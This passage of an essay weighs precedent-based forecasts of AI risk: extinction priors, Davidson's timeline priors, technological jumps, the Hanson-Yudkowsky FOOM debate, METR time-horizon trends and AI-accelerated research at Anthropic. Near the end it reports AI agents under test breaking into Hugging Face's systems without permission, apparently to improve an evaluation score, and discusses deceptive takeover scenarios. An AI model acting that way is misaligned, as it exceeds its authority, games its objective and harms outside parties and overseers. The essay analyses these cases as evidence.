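Freitas-Groff sets a and b to 0.5, a common choice for someone with no other information. This gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Laplace's rule of succession sets both to 1, which gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, about twice the first estimate from the same record.

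The count makes a bigger difference. Freitas-Groff gets about nine if he counts distinct categories of invention instead of individual inventions, and about seven if he bases the count on the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening. If, as Bostrom thinks, there were hardly any such threats before the middle of the twentieth century, the count might be only three. The last column of the table adds a Beta(1, 999) prior, which starts with a risk of 1 in 1,000.

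| Threatening inventions so far | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule | Beta(1, 999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| 9 | 5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 6% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 0.1% |

Both of the standard priors start from a 50% chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone, which is hard to believe. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures for this class are probably too high for that reason. The 1 in 1,000 prior hardly changes, because even 81 survivals are weak evidence against such a small risk. Ignorance alone doesn't justify choosing one prior over another, so we'd need some other reason.

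The record is better for ruling out high risks. If each of 81 inventions had an independent 5.5% chance of causing extinction, the chance that none did would be only about 1%. With nine inventions, each would need a risk of about 40% to make survival that unlikely. These calculations also treat our survival as ordinary evidence, which may be a mistake because nobody could have observed our extinction.

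### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

Tom Davidson had faced the same problem with priors two years earlier, when he used precedents to estimate when AI would match humans. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into the research and that nobody has yet built a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

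If she applied Laplace's rule to 64 years of failure, she'd give a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson lowered the starting figure by considering several reference classes:

- Eleven ambitious projects in science and technology succeeded after a median of 75 years.
- Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance each year of resolving a notable open conjecture.
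- Perhaps two past developments transformed work and society as much as human-level AI might.

Davidson chose 1 in 300 as the chance of success in the first year, though he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, which gives about 4% by 2036. The chance is higher if we count researchers' work or computing power instead of years, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

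A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, objects that talking about a "first trial" for advanced AI makes no sense. Davidson can answer that his first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century of effort. People can debate that figure without believing that each year of research is a separate random trial.

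A greater limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems already were to human abilities. His 8% was a starting point in 2021, so it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast now. The exercise did help to show what an extreme view required. Someone who gave a figure well below 5% had to think, before any research had begun, that success would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or else have evidence that Davidson had left out, such as a reason to think researchers were still far from their goal.

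### Sudden jumps in technology

Another survey concerns how suddenly AI might improve, which matters because a jump would give people less time to learn from weaker systems. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in earlier technologies and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stands at 600, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

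AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, while the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The two AI trends in the survey, chess programs and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years of progress, though the image recognition data covered only a short period.

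The 32% is too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, so the trends it studied were especially likely to contain jumps. The later *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that about four of them, or 8% of the 50, would count as large and clear after more thorough research, though it says even this may be too high.

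The figure also depends on the question. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, clear jump somewhere in their recorded history, which spans thousands of years for some trends. Only 1.4% of new data points on an average trend were jumps of this kind. If AI sets ten more records, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one jump is about 13%.

Grace's explanations are more useful for AI than any of these percentages. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none had enough range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the record-holding ship, so steady improvement in range had produced a sudden jump in crossing speed. AI could have similar thresholds, for instance if a system gradually needs less help with research and then one day needs none. To predict such a jump, we'd have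 to know the threshold and track progress towards it.

### Whether any of this bears on losing control

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that we can learn nothing from such classes about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. This is nearly right about most of the classes here. Davidson's priors concern when advanced AI arrives, and the survey of jumps concerns how suddenly, so we can't use either to predict what the AI would do. Asteroids are some guide to how hard it is to kill everyone, but an AI, unlike an asteroid, could look for survivors. Freitas-Groff recognises this difference and thinks the figures for known extinction risks are probably too low for AI.

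The objection is weaker against the species data. Freitas-Groff points out that the pessimists' arguments about AI seeking resources are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. The evidence is mixed, since humans took over much of the planet and the other great apes didn't. The data also don't include a case where one species built another and could test it first. That could make AI safer than the record suggests, which is a reason to adjust the estimate but not to ignore the record.

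Even a little trust in the species data makes some estimates hard to defend. Suppose someone thinks there's a 10% chance that Freitas-Groff's 6.7% average is a good guide to AI, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Her estimate should be 0.67%. To get down to one in a billion, the figure one skeptic gave in the 2024 study, she'd have to think there was only about a 1 in 67 million chance that the average is a good guide. With the primate average of 0.11%, the chance would still have to be about one in a million.

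Near-certainty of extinction has a similar problem. Someone who gives the species average a 20% chance of being a good guide, and thinks extinction is certain if it isn't, should put the risk at 81% (0.8 + 0.2 × 6.7%). To reach 99%, she could give the average only about a 1% chance of being a good guide. Even if she used the highest figure in the species data, the 67% of megafauna genera that died out, she could give that figure only about a 3% chance. It would take a very strong causal argument to justify this.

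Freitas-Groff draws similar conclusions. He thinks the risk is large enough that the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but most of his reference classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half. He considers an existential risk of a few percent, or a little over ten percent, perfectly consistent with the precedents.

Most of the real disagreement still falls within Freitas-Groff's range for 2070, which includes both of the 2022 tournament's medians for 2100, 0.38% and 3%. Governments could reasonably adopt very different policies at each end of that range. Where the estimate should fall depends heavily on whether superhuman AI would affect us as humans affected other animals or as an average ape did, and we'd need evidence about AI itself to settle that.

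## How predictions from precedent and from novelty have fared

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "FOOM". Hanson argued mostly from precedent, while Yudkowsky expected a break with it. FOOM had not happened by December 2026, so the main question is still open, but people can now check some of the smaller predictions each man made.

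### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on Less Wrong, takes its predictions from a single source, the roughly 700 pages that record the debate from 2008 to 2013, to try to avoid cherry-picking. The reviewer kept only predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived, and mostly ones that a debater had made more than once. The reviewer scored them by asking which debater's view would have made what happened more surprising to someone who believed it.

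| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
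| Does progress depend mainly on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | More on computing power | Hanson |

The reviewer puts Hanson slightly ahead, largely because of the last question. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But from 2012 to 2020, the computing power that researchers used to train AI doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000 (2¹⁶), and most of the progress in AI depended on that growth.

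The reviewer also concludes that forecasters should rely on abstractions that have already produced successful predictions, as Hanson recommended. A three-to-two result on five questions is weak support for that, since the margin could not have been narrower. The two questions about sharing are also so similar that Hanson was likely to win both or lose both.

Commenters under the review dispute several of its verdicts. One notes that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse little of what the last one learned, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Others reply that researchers can combine two models by averaging their parameters, though this seems to work only if the models began their training together. Another commenter thinks Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc shows he would have expected today's methods to fail.

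One commenter imagines sending modern chips and research papers back to 2008. The chips might have helped researchers discover modern methods, but the papers alone would have taken them a long way on the computers they had. This is a fair argument that algorithms matter, but it doesn't make the guess about the desktop computer correct. One reader says a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after the time for checking it has passed.

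### Trends in what AI can do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

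METR first found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later found a doubling time of about four months. The table compares METR's horizon estimates, as listed by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with the horizons we get by extrapolating from GPT-4 at each rate.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
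|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 32 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours | 29 hours |

The seven-month trend was nearly right for o1 but almost six times too low for Claude Opus 4.6. The four-month trend was too high throughout because the faster growth came later.

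Extending the line on METR's chart is an argument from precedent, because it assumes that the next AI model will continue the pattern of earlier ones. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's Law, which held for decades. Anyone who says that no past case is evidence about advanced AI can't cite the chart to show that advanced AI is coming soon. Someone who makes only a local novelty claim can cite it, but if she also expects AI to speed up its own development, she should expect the line to bend.

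Forecasters who extended AI's own trends have sometimes been too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, so its forecast period has a year left.

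People who didn't extend a trend often did worse. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observed that events had quickly proved wrong many prominent claims about what AI couldn't do. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress. These errors count against expecting things to go on much as before, but they don't show that precedents are useless. Anyone who had applied the four-month rate to GPT-5 would have expected about 8.5 hours six months later, not far from METR's figure of 12.

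### How much the trend measures

METR's time-horizon range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Other analysts have found problems with the shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. So the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was a smaller achievement than it looks, and the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a larger one.

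The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

In November 2026 METR published new tests with much longer tasks and more tasks that call for judgment, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than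 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The gains in mathematics and programming come largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This bears on whether AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated, as Hanson thought, or could do without most of it, as Yudkowsky thought. The 2023 review left that question open. Yudkowsky counted in his favour a 2017 AI system that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, but the reviewer pointed out that GPT-4 had learned from a large part of everything people have written. Training on checkable answers slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, but today's models still start from human writing.

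Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares them with data from inside AI companies. Agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions) succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and, after some adjustments by Naam, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long, and those based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily for years, are 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, was off by a factor of more than 100.

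Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, while Naam reports that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant while both horizons doubled every four months, ordinary work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart implies.

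OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

Trends in test scores have therefore predicted later test scores well, but they have been much less useful for predicting what AI does in a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor drew that distinction in advance, so Naam's evidence favours them. Someone who expects rapid change can reconcile this evidence with their view by saying that workplaces are a couple of years behind, but that explanation requires the gap to stop widening.

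### Adoption and the electrification pattern

Adoption is a better test of the normal technology thesis than exam results. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who, like him, see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators, while one of his critics points to trends in capabilities.

Individuals have taken up AI far faster than households took up electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using it every week. Electricity didn't reach half of American homes until the mid-1920s, more than forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. But those homes needed wiring, while most of ChatGPT's users already had a phone or a computer. Weekly use could also range from one question to a whole day's work.

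Sales have grown quickly too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms will be slow to buy AI, but they may still be slow to benefit from it, as factory owners were with electric motors.

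Large productivity gains at ordinary firms that hadn't yet reorganised would be evidence against the electrification pattern. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in real-world data than in simulated tests. So the pattern has survived so far, though four years is too short to test a forecast about decades. A pessimist can also accept that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly, because a dangerous system might arise in a laboratory without wide adoption.

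### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI differs from past technologies because it helps to invent its successors, the difference should appear first inside AI companies. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and wording, among other things, and thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk.

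Anthropic has set itself a threshold for extra precautions. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it then let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the main findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for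 about 80% of the speed-up.

On a simple reading of that guess, Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). That is slightly less than a doubling due to AI alone, but METR's range includes one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the company's denial in August now looks doubtful.

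The speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain.

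Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI published more data in November and, Mother Jones reports, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

Anthropic's employees described much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers such self-reports very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be only about twice as productive. For example, if AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, a project takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5).

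If METR is right, the result favours Yudkowsky's prediction that AI researchers would change the trend. The effect was also larger than some people who study AI risk had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Faster invention is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, since they expect the delays to come afterwards. But they conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to keep improving itself, so they should probably lower their confidence somewhat. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that.

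The investigation is also relevant to two of the 2023 verdicts. Anthropic said it removed evidence that could accelerate other AI developers, which makes sense only if improvements in one project can help another, as Hanson predicted. But companies can keep their methods and best models to themselves, so the gains may still stay within one company. METR's finding about training compute partly supports Yudkowsky on algorithms, though Anthropic still uses far more computing power than he once thought necessary.

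METR's report led several people to make bolder predictions. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, as saying the intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027 after all. It also quotes Christiano, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. If he means 20%, and a skeptic says 1%, six months with neither event would favour the skeptic by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.99 / 0.80). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz warns that some people are overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the predicted dates.

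### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, without anyone's permission, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent example of models putting a good evaluation score ahead of what their designers wanted. The Indian Express mentions several other high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents that year.

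When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that extinction from AI had no reference class, nobody could point to a case like this. A system pursued something its developers didn't want and acted on other people's computers to get it. The incident is a precedent for that part of the story pessimists tell, but not for the rest, including extinction, because people discovered the attack and recovered from it.

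Such cases would be hard to turn into a probability. Suppose companies ran a million agents in a year and found ten unauthorised attacks. That is one attack per 100,000 agents, but if the companies noticed only a fifth of the attacks, the true rate is one per 20,000. Even with an accurate rate, we couldn't work out how often a small failure becomes a large one, since nobody has a theory of AI agents to match the physics of asteroids.

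The incident supports the pessimists' claim that a system can do harm simply by pursuing a task, which here was apparently to get a better score. LeCun's claim that AI has no evolved drive to dominate could still be true, but it's less reassuring if a system can attack people without such a drive.

The evidence is less favourable to Yudkowsky's more specific prediction that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would look well behaved until it was nearly certain to win. These agents misbehaved while people could still catch them, which is more like the gradual faults that Christiano expects developers to learn from. Yudkowsky can answer, perhaps rightly, that the agents weren't capable enough to wait. But pessimists who count the attack as evidence of danger would have had to count a year without attacks as at least slight evidence of safety.

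People who expect AI to follow the history of steamboats can explain the incident most easily, because they expect accidents to prompt repairs. OpenAI reports that the working time its staff documented spending on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, and grew faster after it responded to the attack. But steamboat companies often waited for regulators to force them to make repairs, and one company's extra effort after one attack is only weak evidence that AI developers will do better.
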